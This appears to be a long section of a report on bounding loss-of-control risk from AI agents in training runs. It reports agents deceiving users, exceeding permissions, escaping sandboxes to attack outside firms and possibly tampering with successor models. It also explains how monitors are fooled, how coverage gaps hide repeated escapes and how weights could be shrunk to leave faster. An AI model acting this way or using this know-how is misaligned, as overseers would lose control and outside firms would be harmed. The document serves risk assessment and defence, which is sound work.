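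METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its findings on the scenario of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

On means, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

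The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and people could disable or fool them. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring from the inside managed this with modest effort. But a monitor that had also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attacks almost immediately. An agent planning the same attacks would probably have left such notes, because the most capable models still had to reason in written language to do hard tasks.

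METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A requirements test can therefore show that the mild version of a scenario is credible but the severe version is not, and identify the missing skill that accounts for the difference.

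### The 44 incidents

Much of the evidence on motive comes from 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their origins:

- 18 came from METR's own evaluations, where it chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
- 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.
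- Two came from participating companies, which shared them anonymously.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its permissions and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds because the list, like any count of near misses, omits incidents that nobody recorded. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. The count is also a poor guide to which developer has the worst-behaved models, since Anthropic supplied so many of the cases by publishing them.

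Because participation was voluntary, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information from the public version. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. The report's findings of problems are therefore stronger than its findings of no problems, since companies had reasons to withhold bad news but no reason to invent it.

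METR warned that it expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. Its assessment was already two months old when it published that warning.

### Turning the requirements into a score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to turn a similar checklist into a number. They gave 13 models 29 tests, and combined the results into scores between 0 and 1 for misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and evasion of monitoring (*E*). The overall score is

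*M* × *C* × *E*.

A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get their product, 0.12, and a model with a zero for any of the three would get zero. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

The 13 models were tested in 400 simulated cases to see whether the score predicted failures. In these cases, agents could, for example, kill a competing program or trick another agent into sharing its access. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitor missed it. Across the models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

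At that correlation, differences in score account for about 70% of the variation in failure rates. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that range assumes the models are independent, when five of them are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. When Huang and colleagues compared scores and failures for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. This lower figure is more relevant to screening, because a developer already knows which model it is training and wants to know which scenarios to take seriously.

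The score also has no natural cut-off. The correlation would be the same if every failure rate were a thousand times lower, so the score can be used to rank models but not to identify which scores are dangerous. Huang and colleagues describe the current scores as below the level that might enable loss of control, yet one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of the simulated cases.

Those cases also do not show what agents do unprompted. In one, the agent had instructions to archive malicious code in a hidden folder, so an agent that complied may have been obedient rather than badly motivated. The researchers built each scenario from the same traits that went into the score, which makes some correlation likely. One older model, GPT-4.1, served as both the monitor and the judge of whether the agent had done harm, so a blind spot in that model could have affected both roles. Huang and colleagues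 accept that more realistic simulations are needed, and METR put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment.

The study supports checking a model's disposition separately from its ability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, and the researchers attribute the difference to evasion of monitoring. On average, models scored 0.71 on recognising that they were being monitored but only 0.21 on sabotaging the monitor. A developer who tested only whether models recognise monitoring would overestimate the danger from some of them.

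### When something close has already happened

Precedent is the test of credibility that needs the least data. If AI agents have already done something close to what a scenario describes, the scenario is credible, and nobody has to estimate a frequency or argue about motives. An incident should count as close if similar barriers failed and the harm was of a similar kind.

A precedent can show that a scenario is credible, but the lack of one doesn't rule a scenario out. The worst credible scenario for the first example run had agents escaping through a flaw in a package mirror and attacking outside firms. At the start of July 2026, an analyst who insisted on precedent would have rejected it. Later that month, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a very similar service, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent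 root-cause investigations*. The scenario had been just as plausible a few weeks earlier. The problem is worse for irreversible losses, because waiting for a precedent means waiting for the disaster to happen.

### The dispute over loss of control

Experts who apply these tests to loss of control in general reach very different answers, partly because they are testing different things. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Its definition of loss of control requires that people have no clear path to regaining it, so this conclusion concerns the severe end of the range. METR's finding three months later is consistent with it, because small rogue deployments that a company could shut down would not meet that definition.

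*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. Their best argument is that capability is different from power. An AI system can do great damage only if people give it the necessary access, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons not to give that access to a system they can't rely on. Engineers can also limit access with well-tested methods, such as restricted permissions and automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to keep control. They think that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse, and that governments should instead build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They returned to this case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

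In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could accept their whole account and still think there was a 1 in 100 chance of a severe loss of control, which is far above any cut-off that a nuclear or aviation regulator would use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that control can suffice without alignment, that is, even if an AI's aims don't match its developers'. It also objects to treating some risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The second objection seems stronger here, because a new technology's worst outcomes will almost always look speculative beforehand.

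In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the case for taking severe loss of control seriously. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that as AI systems take over AI research, people will have fewer chances to notice problems and will lose the expertise to fix them. Oversight by other AI systems is still unreliable. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors, or escape and form networks that are hard to shut down.

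Which scenarios are credible depends largely on how fast AI progress could accelerate. If AI systems did all the research, progress would accelerate only if the supply of research labour grew fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this balance as a number, *r*, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

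They acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data, that a shortage of computing power might slow everything down, and that AI could speed up safety research too. They also say that gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger such an acceleration, though the newest systems are probably approaching it. Their strongest evidence that the trend is real is Anthropic's own report that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

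### What the summer of 2026 changed

The Hugging Face incident in July made it hard to argue that agents could not escape a test environment, work together in large numbers and attack an outside company. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in a statement that Malwarebytes quotes, and accepted that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, denies that the lesson is about AI going rogue, and argues that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful. But Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, which The Decoder describes, and that evidence doesn't depend on how OpenAI described the event.

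The incident also makes one of METR's findings less reassuring, namely that agents in early 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. A company starts an investigation only when it suspects something. In July, OpenAI took at least a week to trace the misbehaviour to its own models, and even agents that hide poorly can do a great deal in a week if nobody is looking for them.

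No public evidence yet shows agents surviving a determined effort to remove them, so the severe scenarios remain in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could fairly say that better isolation and monitoring would have stopped the July attack, and that OpenAI has since tightened both. Some experts have still become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher who had long expected the technology to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind is a reason to check the requirements again, but it can't replace that check.

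### Four scenarios from the example run

Suppose that the developer uses a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 per run and applies all the tests to four scenarios:

| Scenario | Frequency | Requirements | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' code leaves through the scoring service and disrupts a hosting firm for two days | Keep: about 1 in 20,000 | Keep: agents have the skills, and need only an open connection | Keep: the July attack is close |
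| Agents copy the model's weights to outside computers and keep it running there | Drop: about 1 in 500,000 | Unsettled: motive and stealth are in doubt | Drop: no known case outside simulations |
| The next model learns from this run's transcripts to hide rule-breaking from the monitor | No usable figure | Keep: needs only some successful cheating and a developer who reuses the transcripts | Unclear: cheating is common, but inheriting it is a further step |
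| A later model causes human extinction | No usable figure | Drop for this run: the agents control no vital physical systems and depend on people to maintain their computers | Drop: none is possible |

The tests give the same result for the hosting firm. Its figure is the 1 in 1,000 chance that agents act through the scoring service, multiplied by an assumed 1 in 20 chance that such a case becomes a two-day disruption.

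They disagree most usefully about the stolen weights. The developer reached 1 in 500,000 by multiplying three guesses: 1 in 1,000 for the outside connection, 1 in 50 for reaching the weights file, and 1 in 10 that nobody stops the 44-hour transfer. But the last guess looks much too low when OpenAI needed at least a week to identify its own agents. At 1 in 2, the result is

0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00001,

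or 1 in 100,000, exactly on the cut-off. A single guess decides whether the scenario survives, so the frequency test has contributed almost nothing.

The requirements are more informative. Agents mostly break rules to finish a task, and stealing the weights would not usually help with a programming exercise. METR also found agents weak at stealth. Both findings count against the scenario, but they concern models from early 2026, and the model in the example changes every day. The developer should therefore keep this scenario as the worst credible one of the four until its own tests on the current model show that an essential requirement is not met.

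A frequency test that counted only harm within the 14 days would exclude the inherited trick, because its harm comes later. The wider dispute also has practical consequences for this scenario. In Chan and colleagues' route to extinction, systems corrupt their successors, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary controls to interrupt that sequence. Without settling the dispute, the developer can drop extinction as a scenario for this run and still keep the inherited trick, which is the step it can prevent by checking transcripts before anyone trains on them.

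These cases suggest that precedent is a good reason to list a scenario, but that a lack of precedent is a poor reason to remove one. A better reason to remove a scenario is that something it requires is missing, provided that somebody has tested for that requirement in a way that would have found it. Frequencies are most useful for the parts of a scenario that have a track record, such as how often staff leave a connection open.

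### When to repeat the screening

A developer who removes a scenario because agents can't do something has to notice when they can. Each removal therefore needs a test attached to it and a date by which someone must repeat that test. Other events should prompt a new check immediately:

- A new model, or a version of the model in training that passes a test it used to fail. In the example run, staff could repeat the stealth tests every two days and reconsider the stolen weights if the agents improve.
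- New tools or access, including access that somebody grants by accident. If a grading script needs the internet, the person who opens the connection should first look up which scenarios assumed it was closed.
- A change to the monitor, or a period when it was not working.
- A near miss, or an incident at another developer that involved similar barriers.

A near miss is the hardest of these to act on quickly. METR wants companies to log near misses and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, those researchers would examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and which training might have caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If an agent in the example run reaches an outside address on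 day 9, only five days of training remain, so the full findings could protect only the next run. For the current run, the developer needs a shorter check of the route out, the other agents, and the scenarios based on that route being closed. The developer should keep the run halted until that check is finished.

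## Setting an upper limit on the harm

In one of the scenarios that remained after screening, the agents' code disrupts a hosting firm for two days. Those figures came from a story, and so far nothing explains why the harm would stop at one firm instead of fifty, or end after two days. To replace them with a bound, the developer has to find features of the run that would keep the harm below some level whatever the model's goals, and write down what each feature depends on.

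The harm depends on what the agents can reach, how fast they can act, how long they have before somebody stops them, and how much of the damage people can undo. Strong limits on one of these don't always make up for weak limits on another. For example, if an agent's first action is to publish a hospital's patient records, stopping it a minute later does very little to reduce the harm.

### Limits that hold against any model

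Some limits work the same way however capable or hostile the model is. If the developer's processors can run only 2,000 agents at a time, a cleverer model still gets only 2,000. Other limits hold only while the model lacks some skill or chooses to behave well:

| Limit in the example run | What it restricts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Processors for 2,000 agents | Speed | Agents cannot get computing power elsewhere |
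| Outgoing traffic capped at 100 megabits per second | How much data can leave | Agents cannot change the cap or go around it |
| Sandboxes without internet access | Reach | Agents cannot find a flaw in the sandbox, or another route |
| The monitor | Time before a stop | Agents cannot hide what they are doing |
| Training the model not to attack outsiders | What agents try to do | The model behaves as well in new situations as it did in tests |

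The difference is one of degree, because the traffic cap also assumes that no agent can log in to the network equipment or persuade an employee to raise the limit. But staff can check who has access to that equipment without knowing how capable the model has become. They would need to know that to judge whether the sandbox will hold, because a model that failed to escape on day 3 may succeed on day 10.

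The traffic cap gives a fairly firm limit on theft. At most 45 gigabytes can leave in an hour, or about 2% of the 2-terabyte weights file. About two-thirds of the file could leave in 30 hours, and all of it in 44. However, engineers routinely shrink models by storing each number less precisely, and agents could do that before copying the file. A copy a quarter of the size would take 11 hours to transfer. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still work.

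OpenAI now relies mainly on containment during training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains its frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. If these models fail, that is good evidence that models of similar ability would fail too, but the next model may be better at escaping.

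A design rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is more useful for setting a bound. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not, by itself, give a model access to the internet. If that works, the limit still holds when one assumption about the model's skill is wrong. In the example run, the scoring service would break this rule as soon as somebody opened its connection.

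### Counting actions

The simplest calculation combines speed and time:

actions before the stop = agents × actions per minute × minutes

Suppose that each of the 2,000 agents takes 2 actions a minute, where an action is one use of a tool, such as running a command. For the time, the developer could adopt the rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 more minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That gives

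2,000 × 2 × 60 = 240,000 actions.

If the stop takes 30 hours instead, the total is 7.2 million actions. The whole 14-day run has about 80 million, so the agents would take 0.3% of the run's actions before they are stopped in the first case and 9% in the second.

The rule sensibly requires staff to pause if they are in doubt. The engineer who assumed an alert was false and left it until morning would have broken the rule.

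Still, 60 minutes is a target, and it is counted only from when the monitoring detects a problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in frontier RL runs, a reviewing model checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For agents that work for hours at a time, waiting for a check could therefore add half an hour, bringing the total to 360,000 actions.

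### From actions to harm

The number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Most of the 240,000 would probably be ordinary programming, because agents that hadn't found the way out would carry on with their tasks. But a single action can delete a database, or start a program that sends thousands of requests a minute without further instructions.

The July attack on Hugging Face took about 17,600 automated actions, which gives a rough way to convert actions into victims. If every attack took that many, 240,000 actions in an hour would be enough for 13 attacks, and 7.2 million in 30 hours would be enough for 409. Suppose each attack has one victim, who loses at most $20 million. The limit on harm is then $260 million after an hour and about $8.2 billion after 30 hours.

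The same figures also imply a deadline. At $20 million each, 50 victims would bring the damage to California's $1 billion threshold. The agents could complete the 880,000 actions needed for 50 attacks in 3 hours and 40 minutes. To stay below the threshold, the developer would need someone to stop the run before then.

Both assumptions behind the deadline could easily be wrong. More skilful agents would need fewer actions for each attack, so the deadline should shorten as the model improves. The $20 million figure depends on who the victims are. If agents break into a firm that hosts other businesses or distributes software, its customers may lose much more than the firm. In July the agents reached several organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) counts four unnamed services besides Hugging Face.

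The developer has more control over the model's reach than over its skill. If the grading script needs one package, staff can copy that package into the internal network by hand and leave the connection closed. This is less convenient than using an automatic mirror, but the model in the first example run got out through the mirror.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a run

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack with its new safeguards in place to test whether its new monitoring would have caught the attack in time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the security team received an alert roughly half an hour after the escape. In the original incident, the agents did not break into Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. If staff had then followed the August rule, they would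 have paused the agents at least 29 hours before the break-in.

That is a large margin, but the test was easy. OpenAI built the expanded monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what the agents had done. A recording also can't react to a monitor as live agents might. And the replay tested only the alert, whereas in the real incident people also had to respond to one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that a monitoring tool alerted it on 27 June, two weeks before the attack began. That gap is as long as the entire example run.

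An incident in September was a better test, because nobody had planned it. During training, a model reached an outside chatbot by using a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, somebody shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

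The alert came in half the time OpenAI allows, but the pause seems to have taken about five times as long as it should. If the two and a half hours began with the review, the model had about 168 minutes in all. In the example run, the model would take 672,000 actions in that time, and the developer would have less than an hour left before the $1 billion deadline.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that deals with part of this delay. *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. Once staff or a monitor withdraws permission, the job gets no more output from the model, even if the job's own code ignores an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that the software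 refuses every request if Control Room fails. The system covers research work, and OpenAI has separate ways to shut down models that serve customers.

This is close to a limit that holds against any model, provided the model is running on OpenAI's research computers and can't tamper with the check. But the 35-second delay is only a small part of the problem. At the example run's pace, agents take about 2,300 actions in that time, or 1% of the 240,000. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, which would prevent those 2,300 actions, but staff would prevent 40,000 by making their decision ten minutes sooner.

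An automatic stop would avoid the wait for a decision. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the alert came after 15 minutes, as in September, and the job stopped 35 seconds later, agents in the example run could take about 62,000 actions.

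These times are the company's own claims. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms matters because staff who keep losing work to them will want to make the automatic stop less sensitive.

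Control Room also stops only the model's output, so any program already at the hosting firm will keep running. The September incident suggests that such a program might get new instructions after the halt by querying another company's chatbot.

### What the monitors do not cover

These stopping times do little to limit the harm if the misbehaving agents are not monitored. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. By November, it was monitoring frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. Business Today reports that the monitoring also covers all frontier RL runs and evaluations.

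Whether "most" is enough depends on how the gaps are arranged. Suppose that monitors cover 90% of what agents do, and catch 95% of the escape attempts within that 90%. The chance that they miss a single attempt is

1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

If agents make three attempts, each in an independently chosen place, the chance that all three go unseen is

0.145³ ≈ 0.3%.

But if all three happen in the same area, the monitors cover either all of them or none. The chance that nobody sees any of them is then

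0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 10%.

The result hardly changes if the agents make 100 attempts, because the same gap causes the monitors to miss every one. A detector that caught 99% of attempts instead of 95% would still leave the chance at about 10%, whereas raising the coverage to 99% would reduce it to about 1%.

For the example run, 10% is the more realistic figure. The 2,000 agents share one network and one type of sandbox, so if the monitor can't detect one agent using a particular route, it probably can't detect the others. In that case the 60-minute limit doesn't apply, and the agents could have up to 14 days and 80 million actions unless an outsider notices them first. KQED reports that in July Hugging Face noticed the attack and ended it without OpenAI's help. The developer can hope that a victim would do the same, but it shouldn't count the victim's security team as one of its own limits.

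Full coverage takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the amount needed to run the models it watches. Random checks use less, and agents can't predict which activity will be checked. In the version NDTV Profit describes, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening on for closer review. Frontier RL runs skip that screening and go straight to the reviewing model. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of review, reviewers would have about an even chance of seeing at least one of 14 attempts, and about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 59. Random checks are therefore good at catching actions that an agent repeats many times, but will usually miss an action it takes only once.

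### Harm that continues after the stop

The calculation so far assumes that the harm stops growing when the run stops. That assumption fails if agents copy the model's weights to outside computers. The copy has no connection to Control Room, and the engineer can't halt it, so there is no number of minutes to put into the formula.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, suggests in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an AI system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware. It might pay for the service itself, or the people paying might not know it is there. Nobody would then be able to switch it off, and it could spread by breaking into more machines or finding money to rent them.

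Other experts quoted in the same article think talk of rogue AI is misleading. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents in this year's incidents did what their training rewarded and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. If they are right, competent engineers can make an escape much less likely. That is a good reason to spend money on sandboxes, but it doesn't limit what a copy could do once it was out.

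For the stolen weights, the developer can give a deadline for its response, but it can't honestly give a maximum harm in dollars. The deadline is the 11 hours that agents need to send out a shrunken copy. The August rule would easily meet it, as would the slower response in September, but a two-week response would not. Encrypting the weights gives some protection even if agents reach the file, as long as they can't also get the key. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists encryption and weight protection among the controls that OpenAI added for its Astra model.

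Tampering with a later model is different because most of the harm comes after the run has finished. The developer can undo the tampering as long as it has a clean earlier version of the model and knows when the tampering began. Suppose agents start altering the training data on day 9 and staff notice at the end of day 12. The developer can go back to the version saved at the end of day 8, losing four days of work. If nobody can tell when the tampering began, the developer may have to discard the whole run.

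If nobody notices until the later model is in use, the limits on the example run no longer cap the harm. The harm then depends on what the later model can reach, which may include millions of users and their systems. The developer could prevent this by keeping the transcripts out of all further training until somebody has checked them. It should also treat that check as one of the barriers in the scenario and name a person to be in charge of it.

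Even a short attack can do permanent harm to outsiders. A developer can restore its own files from backups, but it can't ensure that a hosting firm's customers have backups of theirs. It also can't take back private data that somebody else has copied, or bring a patient back to life. The developer should therefore list permanent harms separately instead of adding them to a total that also includes lost working hours.

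### What could stop a copy that has escaped

Governments might be able to limit the harm from an escaped model when its developer can't. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, examines three drastic measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States would need about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land, with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover. Even then the result would be very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field's strength to a tenth, and large computing centres may have similar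 protection. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The pulses would probably also damage the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Vermeer therefore thinks the option makes sense only if the AI threatens the survival of humanity or of the US government.

Another measure is to shut down the whole internet by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This would slow the AI's spread but also disrupt essential services, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative routes. The remaining option is to release a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one. Nobody knows whether that would work against a sophisticated AI, and people might lose control of the second AI too.

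Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. He calls the study preliminary. It covers only the most extreme case and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it gives no reason to think that a single stolen copy on one rented cluster would be unstoppable.

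In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) considered that milder case, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. They find that even then, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off the system's electricity. If the private firms didn't act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. Officials might also struggle to find the machines. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own backup power.

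Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. California's recent proposal for emergency shutdown orders could have the same weakness unless the state works out how to enforce an order against a data centre with its own generators.

In the example run, the hosting firm can end the trouble on its systems fastest by switching off the affected machines itself. The developer can't force it to, but can prepare a message explaining what the programs are and how to recognise them. Before the run begins, the developer can also decide who will send the message and during which hours of the night they may do so without consulting a lawyer.

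## Setting an upper limit on the probability

The probabilities in the example run are still guesses, including the 1 in 1,000 chance that agents act on outside systems through the scoring service. The developer needs evidence to replace these guesses with upper limits, and the simplest kind is a test. Suppose staff put the model through 100,000 episodes like those in the run, and it never tries to get out.

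### What a clean record allows

If each episode has a chance *p* of failure, and the episodes are independent, the chance of *n* episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

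After 100,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the chance of failure is 3 in 100,000 per episode, which still allows for 300 expected failures in a run of 10 million episodes. Getting below one expected failure takes more than 30 million clean tests, three times the number of episodes in the run. Even one expected failure is a poor standard, because it means a 63% chance of at least one. The cut-off for credible scenarios was a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure in the whole run. To show by testing alone that the chance is lower than that, staff would need 3 trillion clean episodes, which would take about 11,500 years at the run's pace.

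Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) considers programs that control aircraft, which may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this limit takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. The paper also examines a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that the others can compensate when one fails. The combined reliability looks excellent if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence at that level would take an equally impossible amount of testing. The same is true of confirming that a sandbox and a monitor fail independently.

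Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by considering what a clean record implies about the future. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate, then after *n* clean trials the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is roughly

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of lasting another year. For the example run, the chance of 10 million clean episodes after 100,000 clean tests is about 1%. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume no prior knowledge of the failure rate. A developer with good reasons to expect few failures can claim a higher chance of success, but most of its confidence then comes from those reasons, so it has to defend them separately.

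### When 10 million episodes count as one trial

Even these limits are too low, because the episodes in a run share a network, a configuration and a model, so they are not independent. If somebody opens the scoring service's connection on day 5, every later episode could escape through it. For that kind of failure, each run counts as one trial. A developer that has completed ten similar runs without an escape can therefore set a 95% upper limit of only 26% on the probability of an escape per run, even if those runs contained 100 million episodes.

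The model also changes during training. In an assessment of its models' security incidents, Anthropic (2026) describes a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after Anthropic deliberately trained it in a way that encouraged cheating. A reinforcement-learning run can encourage cheating by accident, so staff would have to repeat their 100,000 tests as the model changes and apply the rule of three to each version separately.

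### Rates from real tests

When a test does produce failures, it gives a range for the rate. In July's tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The exact 95% interval is about 4% to 15%. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also gives enough detail to separate the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | 95% limits |
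|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | Up to 7%, by the rule of three |

The 8% therefore averages results from very different models, and would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The intervals are also too narrow, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single agent's sustained activity.

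The conditions were also unusual. The agent had open internet access and reduced safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led it to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI's figure is closest to the chance that an agent misuses an open connection when given a very hard security task, which is only part of what the developer needs.

### Choosing what to divide by

Breaches look much rarer in Anthropic's records, but the rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) clarifies that 141,006 is the number of evaluation runs the company reviewed in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", whether or not it went online. The three incidents involved six runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company.

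Anthropic later found that its search had missed some transcripts, and that these included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The incidents therefore support at least three rates:

| Count | Rate | Breaches implied in 10 million episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | 213 | 44 to 622 |
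| 6 runs in 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 426 | 156 to 926 |
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.3 |

The choice of denominator changes the answer by a factor of nearly 3,000, far more than the sampling error in any row. The 481 million transcripts include training environments and tests unrelated to security, many of which gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone, so using the last row for a run full of security tasks would be a serious mistake.

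The first two rows have a different problem, which is that runs and episodes differ in length. The seven runs with breaches lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, while an episode in the example run lasts four minutes on average. If a typical run among the 141,006 lasted ten hours, which is only an assumption, the example run's 672,000 agent-hours would be equivalent to about 67,000 such runs. The second rate would then imply about three breaches instead of 426.

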